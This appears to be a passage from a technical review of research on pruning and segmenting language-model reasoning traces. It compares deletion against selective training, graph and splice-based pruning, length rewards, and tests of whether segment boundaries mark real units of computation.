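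The trained models behaved much as this account would predict. More than 92% of the responses from a model trained on shuffled steps opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models' responses also referred to earlier calculations that weren't there, or included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The order of steps therefore matters when a model produces a trace, even when it hardly affects the model's use of an existing one.

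### Keeping a segment without learning to write it

If gaps in the shortened traces cause the harm, it might be better to keep the weak segments but not train the model to imitate them. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) compares this approach with removing the segments.

They split traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and scored each segment with integrated gradients. This method starts from an input in which blank padding takes the place of the real tokens, changes it gradually into the real text, and adds up how strongly each token affects the prediction of the correct answer along the way. A token's total is positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Two measures then summarise a segment of N tokens:

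strength = Σ |attribution| ÷ √N

consistency = |Σ attribution| ÷ Σ |attribution|

If a segment's four tokens have attributions of 3, −1, 2 and −2, its strength is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and its consistency is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The researchers rank the segments by strength and take the strongest until they account for 70% of the total. They then drop any with a consistency above 0.8, reasoning that text whose attributions all have the same sign is usually a restatement or a serious mistake. About a third of the segments remain, containing 45% of the tokens.

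In the pruning version, the researchers delete the unimportant segments before training. In the selective version, the model reads the whole trace, but only the tokens in important segments count towards the loss. They also tried both versions with other ways of choosing segments, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1 and 817 training questions. The table gives average accuracy over six test sets, with several answers sampled per question.

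| How the researchers chose the segments to keep | Other segments deleted | Other segments kept as context only |
|---|---|---|
| All segments (full trace) | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Everything up to the first correct solution | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Segments that raise confidence in the answer | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| Entropy | 45.9% | 51.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 49.2% | 51.7% |
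| Random choice | Not reported | 50.8% |

Every form of deletion lowered accuracy, by 1.5 to 6.2 points, while every form of selective training stayed within a point of the full trace. However, when the model always picked its most probable next token, cutting at the first correct solution raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.2%. That gain is uncertain because the model gives only one answer per question in that mode, and the paper lists the accuracy with full traces as 43.5% in one table and 44.8% in three others.

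With most of the methods, the segments labeled "unimportant" seem to have been useful as context. A sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" makes sense only after the calculation it refers to. If pruning removes the calculation, the model learns to write the objection after something else, which is a milder version of what happens when it trains on shuffled steps.

That explanation can't apply to the cut at the first correct solution, because this cut leaves no gap. In both versions, the model learns from the same opening part of the trace, with the same text before every word. But the pruned trace ends at the first correct solution, which teaches the model to stop at its first solution, while the selective trace continues and doesn't teach it to stop. The output lengths support this, averaging 6,846 tokens after pruning and 9,492 after selective training. Accuracy is 3.8 points lower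 after pruning, probably because the model stops sooner on new questions, where its first solution may be wrong.

Selective training doesn't show that models can do without the unselected segments, because a model that isn't trained on a kind of text will keep writing it as before. When integrated gradients selected the segments, outputs became only 6.5% shorter, falling from 10,043 tokens to 9,388. Training on a random third of the segments worked as well as training on the full trace, so most of the result doesn't depend on finding the important segments. The largest gain Wang, Liu and Ren report is 4.7% in relative terms, or 2.1 points, in the single-answer mode.

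Wang, Liu and Ren's analysis also appears to conflict with pruning by entropy. The segments they identify as important tend to have lower entropy than the others, whereas Li, Zhong and colleagues delete low-entropy steps first. Both findings can hold, because Li, Zhong and colleagues add up the entropy of every token in a step, which tends to give longer steps higher scores, and Wang, Liu and Ren's important segments are longer than average. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason not to treat any one of these scores as a general measure of usefulness.

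### Cutting by consequence and by comparison

The Prune-on-Logic labels depend on what a step looks like. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) also build a graph of each trace, but they take into account how many later steps depend on a step. A language model labels each node as progress or review. The researchers then delete a review node if fewer than two later nodes depend on it, directly or through other nodes, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth.

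In the bases trace, nothing depends on the check that 196 ÷ 28 = 7 except perhaps a restated answer, so the rule would remove it. If the check had failed, the correction and all the work after it would depend on it, and the rule would keep the check unless it came very late. The rule relies on hindsight, as Xu and colleagues' cut does. A model starts a check before the result is available, so it can't learn to make only the checks that find errors. At best, it can learn when errors are likely.

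This pruning reduced the average trace from 6,468 tokens to 4,439 and the average number of review nodes from 16.8 to 4.5. Yuan and colleagues then had an R1-derived Qwen model with 7 billion parameters read 1,000 of the traces and answer from them. Its accuracy was 98.95% with the full text and 93.70% with the pruned text. But when they trained the same model, starting with these pruned traces, its average accuracy on five sets of new problems rose slightly, from 59.72% to 60.95%, and its outputs shrank by 43%.

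So the deleted nodes did contain something that a model reading the traces could use, even though a model can learn to do just as well with less of such text. The second result does not come from pruning alone, since the training had two further stages, described below, which rewarded correct answers and short responses. The paper shows the effect of the first stage by itself only in a chart.

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample 16 traces for each question and look for steps with the same meaning in different traces, rather than sorting steps by function. If two traces reach "b + 7 divides 56", a program can join the quickest route to that line from one trace to the quickest route onwards from the other. To avoid false matches, the program merges traces only if doing so doesn't make the text less predictable.

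Splicing traces assumes that each step depends mainly on the step just before it. Pan and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the model's attention falls mostly on recent tokens. But a step may refer back to a definition from much earlier, which the spliced trace might not contain.

After being trained to prefer short correct traces over longer or incorrect ones, the models used 28.1% fewer tokens on average, counting only correct answers. Most of this reduction doesn't seem to require splicing. When Pan and colleagues applied the same training objective to pairs in which the preferred trace was simply the shortest correct one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with 2,373 tokens per correct answer, compared with 93.0% and 2,170 tokens using ChainPrune.

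Four of the methods have results for this same Qwen model on the same 500 problems.

| Source | What the training text leaves out | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Yuan and colleagues | All steps labelled as verification | 82.8% (trained on uncut traces) | 86.0% | Not reported for this set |
| Xu and colleagues | Everything after the first correct conclusion | 87.8% | 86.8% | −42% |
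| Yuan and colleagues | Reviews that are late or have few consequences | 89.2% | 88.8% | −32% |
| Pan and colleagues | Detours, compared with other traces | 92.4% | 93.0% | −43% |

Starting accuracy for nominally the same model varies by almost 5 points even among the three papers that tested it without extra training, presumably because their length limits and sampling differ. This variation is larger than any change due to pruning, so we can't compare results across papers to learn which kind of text is safest to remove. The three methods in the lower rows leave out quite different kinds of text but get similar results. We would expect this if a trained model can shorten its traces in many ways, so it gives little support to the idea that each method has found the parts that don't contribute to the computation.

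### When step scores become rewards

In the methods described so far, researchers mostly edit or select text and train the model to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and receives higher rewards for better ones, so a step's score can affect training without anyone deleting the step.

Yuan and colleagues do this in the second stage of their training. They sample several traces for each question and give each a redundancy score:

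redundancy = (review nodes ÷ all nodes) + (tokens in the trace ÷ average tokens for that question)

A trace with 6 review nodes out of 10 that is 20% longer than average scores 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. One with 2 out of 10 that is 20% shorter scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. If both reach the correct answer, the model learns to prefer the second. In the third stage, the reward depends only on correctness and length, so it favours any shorter trace, whatever kind of step is missing.

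After all three stages, the model wrote "wait", "but" and "check" less often and "therefore" more often. The review labels may not be the cause, because two of the three pressures on the model only pushed it to be brief, and reflections may be the easiest thing to drop.

Li, Bai and colleagues' method, IGPO, uses their interventional step credit, a score that is more likely to measure dependence. A second model predicts which steps have high credit, and its predictions become part of the training signal. IGPO reduced the number of tokens by up to 62%.

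Training of this kind can correct some scoring errors. If two steps can replace each other and both receive low importance scores, deleting both will lose the answer. A model under reinforcement learning that drops both will start to get questions wrong and lose reward, which should push it to keep one. The model may also move a calculation into another sentence or learn to do it without writing it out.

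This flexibility makes reinforcement learning useful for shortening traces but a poor way to validate a step score. The model can reach a short, accurate trace even if some of the scores are wrong, because the reward for correct answers compensates for the errors. A better test would repeat the training with the same share of steps marked as important at random. In Wang, Liu and Ren's experiment, random segments came within a point of the best method, so the size of the saving alone is not evidence that a score identifies the right steps.

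## Whether segment boundaries mark real units of computation

Every result so far depends on how researchers divided the traces into segments before the experiment. They usually choose the boundaries for practical reasons. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits traces at blank lines because other researchers do, and acknowledges that few experiments have tested such rules.

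The choice of segment boundaries matters because a claim such as "the model doesn't need this step" depends on the step being a functional unit of the reasoning. If the boundaries are arbitrary, the claim may reflect the cutting rule more than the model.

### Four tests of a boundary

A boundary has a good claim to be real if it passes these tests:

1. Removing a whole segment does less damage than removing an equally long span that crosses the boundary.
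2. Effects inside a segment go together, so that once one part is gone, the rest is of little use.
3. Conclusions stay the same when the researcher divides the trace more finely or more coarsely.
4. The model's internal state changes more at the boundary than elsewhere.

An invented example shows how the first two work. A trace contains two separate derivations of the answer, one with steps A1 and A2 and the other with steps B1 and B2. The model answers correctly if it can read at least one complete derivation and fails otherwise.

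| Steps removed | Steps left | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (first derivation) | B1 and B2 | Correct |
| B1 and B2 (second derivation) | A1 and A2 | Correct |
| A2 and B1 (across the boundary) | A1 and B2 | Wrong |

Each removal deletes two neighbouring steps, but only the removal that crosses the boundary breaks both derivations. The example also passes the second test. Once A1 is gone, A2 is useless, so deleting A2 as well has no further effect. Deleting A1 and B1 together loses the answer, although the model still reaches it when only one of them is deleted.

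The first test works only if the model needs some steps of the trace but not others. Every removal in the table fails if the answer needs all four steps, and every removal succeeds if the model can answer without a trace. Removing a span that crosses a full stop also leaves two broken sentences, and the model may do worse simply because the text is garbled. To avoid this, a researcher could move the boundaries of thoughts by whole sentences, or block attention to a span instead of deleting it.

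### How researchers cut traces

Most segmentation rules follow punctuation, layout or wording. *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several of them for a training method in which a teacher model redrafts parts of a student's trace. The rules extend each segment outwards from a chosen point to the nearest full stop, comma or line break, or to a fixed length of 2,048 tokens. According to the paper, a comma can separate an operation from its justification, and a line break may only reflect layout.

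Two other papers use the model's token probabilities or attention to find boundaries. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) cuts at keywords by default, but also tries cutting at local minima in the probability of the written tokens. The idea is that a model has more ways to continue when it starts a new segment, so it is less sure of the next token. *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (2026) presents a method for shrinking the results that a model stores for earlier tokens. The method normally cuts at blank lines, but an alternative rule places a boundary wherever the attention received by neighbouring tokens differs by more than twice the median difference.

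Rules like these produce boundaries even in noise, so getting boundaries from a trace isn't evidence that the trace has real ones. In a sequence of independent random numbers, a third of the values are lower than both of their neighbours. If changes in attention followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 18% of tokens would have a change more than twice the median size.

| Where the cut falls | Example | What can go wrong |
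|---|---|---|
| End punctuation | Scalena and colleagues | The important change may happen mid-sentence |
| Line breaks | *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* | The break may be only layout |
| Blank lines | *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* | One paragraph may do several jobs |
| Blank lines, with blocks merged to about 256 tokens | Guan and colleagues | Length decides which blocks belong together |
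| Keywords such as "wait" | Yuan and colleagues | The word may be a habit of style |
| Labels from a language model | Zhao, Yuan and colleagues | The cut depends on the labeller's judgment |
| Dips in token probability | *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* | Random variation also produces dips |

Some methods combine segmentation rules. Yuan and colleagues cut the trace at keywords, then have a language model merge the pieces into nodes that are each meant to be complete and serve one function. They also asked people to check whether a sample of nodes met these criteria. This check can show that a node reads as one idea, but the reasoning model may still have computed that idea in several places.

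The segmentation rules produce different boundaries even on the hall trace from the opening section. Splitting it by sentence gives seven boundaries, by paragraph three, by episode three, and by thought one. The only boundary common to all four is the one after sentence 4, where the first calculation ends and the check begins. The paragraph break after sentence 6 separates the plan for the check from the arithmetic that carries it out.

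### The removable share depends on the unit

Suppose a trace has ten thoughts of ten sentences each, and the answer depends on exactly ten of the 100 sentences. A thought can be removed only if it contains none of those ten sentences.

| Location of the ten needed sentences | Removable sentences | Removable thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| One in each thought | 90% | 0% |
| Scattered at random | 90% | About 33% on average |
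| All in one thought | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, one researcher could correctly report that 90% of the trace is redundant and another that none of it is, because they divided it into segments of different sizes. A redundancy figure therefore means little without the segment size used to measure it.

The middle row provides a baseline. If far more than a third of the thoughts were removable, the needed sentences would have to be clustered. That still wouldn't prove the thoughts were the right units, because neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same thing, so any blocks of ten might show some clustering. To test this, the researcher would have to shift the blocks by five sentences and count again. If the original boundaries are real, more blocks should be removable with them than with the shifted ones.

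Changing the length of the segments can also change a result by chance alone. Guan and colleagues, who located the most accurate cut in each trace, divided the same traces again into steps averaging about 128 and 512 tokens. They compared only the lengths of the new steps and did not generate answers at the new cuts. We can estimate part of the effect from the example in the section on stopping early, where the model's true accuracy is 50% throughout. With 10 cuts, the best one's measured accuracy is about 19 points too high. The error rises to almost 23 points with 20 cuts and about 26 with 40. Halving the step length doubles the number of cuts, so it would make the model appear to overthink more even if its reasoning had not changed.

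### Natural cuts against arbitrary ones

A few experiments compare natural boundaries with arbitrary ones, though for purposes other than pruning. *Think in Sentences* (2026), the closest to the first test, inserts extra delimiters into a model's input. Delimiters at the ends of sentences consistently helped more than the same number at random positions, which gave only a modest improvement. The difference must therefore come from where the delimiters are placed.

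The same paper also tried placing a delimiter every fixed number of tokens. This worked less well than placing them at sentence ends, and the best intervals were 32 to 64 tokens, the typical length of a sentence in the test data. So spacing seems to matter as well as position. But the experiment doesn't show that a model computes its own trace one sentence at a time, because the sentences were in the model's input and a delimiter in the middle of a phrase can disrupt its reading.

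*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests, by contrast, that badly placed boundaries do little harm, at least when they determine when a second model scores unfinished reasoning. The scores help to choose between possible continuations. For maths, the default was to score at blank lines. Scoring every 128 tokens, even in the middle of an equation, came close to the default's accuracy and needed fewer scores. Scoring every 64 tokens lowered accuracy, but it also increased the number of choices, so the placement of the boundaries may not be the cause.

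A third comparison concerns labels. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divides traces at blank lines and labels the mental processes in each piece. Across the whole collection, 82.2% of the pieces contained exactly one kind of process, about 16% contained two, and about 2% contained more. On a random sample of 100 traces, the researchers also split the text into sentences:

| Division of the 100 sampled traces | Pieces per trace | Pieces with one process | Pieces with several (calculated) |
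|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 111.7 | 73.2% | About 30 per trace |
| Sentences | 182.3 | 89.0% | About 20 per trace |

The paper concludes that paragraphs are a practical compromise, since splitting into sentences costs 1.63 times as much to label and leaves the overall mix of processes broadly similar. The last column gives less support to the idea of a natural unit, because splitting into sentences removed only about a third of the mixed pieces, and some 20 sentences in each trace still did more than one job. Smaller pieces also tend to be purer wherever the cuts fall, so a useful test would compare the paragraphs with others of the same length whose boundaries had been moved. Splitting at blank lines gave 82.2% purity on the full collection but 73.2% on the sample, a gap large enough to suggest that purity varies a lot between traces or between rounds of labelling.

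None of the deletion experiments in the earlier sections has a control with misplaced boundaries. Li, Zhong and colleagues deleted random steps, and Xu and colleagues cut training traces at random segments, but their cuts still fell between segments.

A proper control for thoughts would be fairly simple. A researcher would delete one thought at a time, hide every statement of the answer in the remaining text, and force the model to answer. They would then repeat the deletions with a window of the same length, shifted by a quarter, a half and three quarters of a thought, rounded to the nearest whole sentence. If thoughts are units of computation, the damage should be smallest with no shift and largest at a shift of around half a thought. If the damage is the same at every shift, cutting at the keywords is no better than cutting elsewhere.

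### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that sentences are meaningful units in the model's computation as well as for the reader. For each attention head in the 14-billion-parameter R1-derived Qwen model, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four sentences later.

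Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too (correlation 0.67). The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

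A sentence's position could produce some of this effect. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidates their findings, though their only correction was to leave out nearby pairs of sentences.

They then switched off receiver heads to test whether the model's accuracy depended on them. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer. The two sets overlapped somewhat in late layers where most heads were receiver heads. The table shows accuracy on 32 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each.

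| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Comparison heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads switched off, the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than other heads, but not overwhelmingly more. Switching off the comparison heads caused a loss of 26.8 points, nearly three quarters of the 36.4 lost by switching off receiver heads.

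This result is better evidence about the heads than about sentences, because Bogdan and colleagues averaged attention within each sentence before looking for peaks. They would have found peaks in sentences whatever the head was attending to. Moving the boundaries would help here too, by showing whether a head attends to a whole sentence or to one token in it. If a head attends evenly to all 20 tokens of a sentence, moving the boundaries by ten tokens splits the peak between two spans and cuts its height by about half. If the head attends to a single token, such as a number or the full stop, one span keeps the full peak wherever the boundaries fall. A split peak would therefore be some evidence that the sentence is a unit for that head, rather than just the span that contains an important token.

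### Blocking attention to a sentence

A model can attend to a sentence without using it. Bogdan and colleagues' other test blocks attention to one sentence at a time to show whether later sentences depend on it. This also avoids the broken sentences that deletion can leave.

They compared the resulting map of dependencies between sentences with the one from resampling. The rank correlation between the two maps averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34. Squaring these figures suggests that the rankings share about 4% of their variation overall and 12% for these nearby sentences.

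Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between attention blocking and resampling substantial, because the two methods measure different things. Blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling is noisy and also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. This is a fair defence of the methods but weaker support for a particular map of the trace, since two maps that agree this loosely could lead a researcher to draw quite different boundaries. Part of the agreement may also come from distance, if both effects fade as sentences get further apart. The paper also acknowledges that blocking a sentence puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

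The case study of the hexadecimal number better illustrates what a larger unit might look like. Bogdan and colleagues used the attention patterns to divide the trace into chunks. Sentences 13 to 19 set up a formula, 20 to 33 compute the decimal value, and 34 to 41 work out the number of binary digits. Blocking attention to sentence 32, which gives the decimal value as 419,430, had an especially strong effect on sentence 46, which begins a check, and on sentence 59, which confirms the value.

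This resembles a unit that does its work internally and passes on one result. To pass the second test, though, the products and running totals inside the chunk would also have to matter much less to later text than the final value does. In this trace, sentences 50 to 58 repeat those products and totals almost word for word, so the check may well draw on them too. The chunk could therefore be a unit with respect to the answer but not with respect to the check.

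### A change of state at the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues address the fourth test more directly by training classifiers, called probes, to detect the commitment boundary. A probe uses the activations at the last token of each recent sentence to classify the model as having no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final answer.

The table gives the results for the first signal of a final answer on MATH-500.

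| Result | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal exactly at the boundary | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| Signal within two steps after it | 92% | 62% | 98% |
| Signal before it | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| No signal | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Median delay | 9% | 30% | 19% |

The probes rarely identify the exact sentence. According to the second row, they usually come close for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen, but the last row makes this doubtful for Qwen. The paper's text defines the delay as a fraction of the trace, so if nearly every signal came within two steps, a typical delay of 19% would require traces of about ten sentences, which is very short for a reasoning model. An appendix reports rates of detection and early signals that add up to 100% for each model's best probe, as they would if "detection" counted every signal after the boundary, however late.

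The evidence is stronger for gpt-oss-20b because, in a separate test, the median signal came one sentence after the boundary. The appendix also describes a better probe for Gemma, which had a 95% detection rate and missed no traces, but the same doubt about what "detection" means applies.

Some of the error may come from how Scalena and colleagues trained the probes. The training labels change to "final" when the model's answer matches its eventual one and its confidence has passed the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The commitment boundary is the largest single jump. The label change and the jump can fall in different sentences, so a probe that predicts its labels perfectly could still miss the boundary.

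Even a probe that always found the boundary would show only that the model had changed state, which divides the trace into two parts. In a trace of 100 sentences, this provides no evidence about the other boundaries, or about whether the sentence where the change occurs is a single unit of computation.

The probes also take readings only at the ends of sentences, so the readings don't show whether the change happened there or several words earlier. Scalena and colleagues note that a model may settle on an answer in the middle of a sentence. In "10 × 40 = 400 seats", this could happen at the equals sign. They found that the last token was more informative than an average over recent tokens. This could be because the model gathers its results at the end of a sentence, or because the last token has the most text to draw on. Separating these explanations would require readings at every token,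 to see whether the large changes cluster at full stops.

Keywords don't reliably mark the change either. "Wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Only "let's" was somewhat more common before it, and only in two of the three models. A rule that cuts at "wait" therefore often cuts where the model's answer isn't changing. The pieces could still be units in the way the two derivations are, with each one supporting the answer by itself.

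### Labelling traces by episode

Episodes divide a trace by function, so they might seem a better guide to computation than punctuation. Schoenfeld's original scheme had six: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that it was meant to separate what a student knows from how the student uses that knowledge. Their work covered one model and one dataset. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* automatically applies the labels to many models so that researchers can compare the models.

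*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains a classifier on those sentence labels, taken from the traces of 15 models. Its input is a sentence and the one before it, up to 160 tokens. This should be enough to label a sentence that opens with "Let me verify", but often not the sentences that follow. In the hall trace, a classifier given only sentences 6 and 7 would probably label sentence 7 Implement instead of Verify. The classifier will also reproduce any consistent mistakes in its training labels.

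Labels from other schemes have similar problems. In the study by Bogdan and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as a plan, although it reads as an explanation. It labelled the repeated arithmetic in sentences 50 to 58 as calculation, although its purpose was to check. Borderline cases like these matter because the study's main finding is that plans have more influence than calculations.

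Bogdan and colleagues used a simple classifier to recover their sentence labels from the model's activations. It did fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.71 (1 is perfect), and correctly identified 74% of calculations, 79% of expressions of uncertainty and 83% of sentences that set up the problem. The categories therefore correspond to something the model represents, but this may be little more than the words themselves, since a sentence that begins with "Wait" will produce different activations from one full of digits.

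There is less evidence on the effect of removing each kind of episode. The clearest comparison by function is still the one by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues. Models trained without verification steps kept their accuracy, while models trained without the other reasoning steps lost much of it. But the study's two labels are much coarser than Schoenfeld's, so it doesn't show the effect of removing Read, Plan or Explore separately.

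In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, the training method ConfSFT shortens a model's traces, but each type of episode, including Implement, Explore and Verify, keeps nearly the same share of the tokens. If the surplus text were mainly checking, Verify's share should have fallen. The model seems able to save text in every kind of episode.

A model could shorten its traces and keep the same share of each kind of episode in at least two ways. It could trim each episode a little, or it could drop entire thoughts that contain a plan, a calculation and a check in the usual proportions. Dropping the second thought from the hall trace would change the shares, because that thought is all checking, but many traces contain several complete attempts. Since the shares are the same in both cases, they can't be used to tell whether the model trims episodes or drops whole thoughts. Counting complete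 attempts before and after training would help distinguish the two.

### Functional joints or habits of writing

The best argument that segment boundaries mark real units of computation is that models learned to write from people, who tend to start a new sentence or paragraph when they move to a new task. *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* describes blank lines as reliable markers of a change in meaning. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* cites PRM800K, a large dataset in which people rated the steps of mathematical solutions, as a sign that such breaks often match subgoals. But those steps were already separated by line breaks, so the ratings are weak evidence that people would have put the boundaries there.

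Long calculations have to pass through the written text, which is another reason to expect some real boundaries between units of computation. The place where the model writes an intermediate result is one such boundary if later work depends on that result. A full stop often comes soon afterwards, so it could help locate the boundary even if it plays no part in the computation.

The argument that segment boundaries reflect habits of writing also starts from the fact that models imitate human text. A model can reproduce the form of a new step without doing anything new. For example, models trained on shuffled traces often opened with "Wait" when there was nothing to reconsider. Layout can also vary while the computation stays the same. A model might put the two calculations in the hall trace on one line or two, and a rule based on line breaks would count a different number of steps in each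 case.

These views are compatible if boundaries are clues that vary in reliability. So far, sentences have the best support among the larger units, mainly from the delimiter experiment and the weak but consistent agreement between Bogdan and colleagues' methods. Thoughts and episodes are useful for describing a trace, but most of the experiments that would establish them as units have not been done. Some of the strongest evidence for an intact unit is at the much smaller scale of words. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' tests on AIME, shuffling whole words did far less damage than shuffling tokens, which can break a number into pieces.
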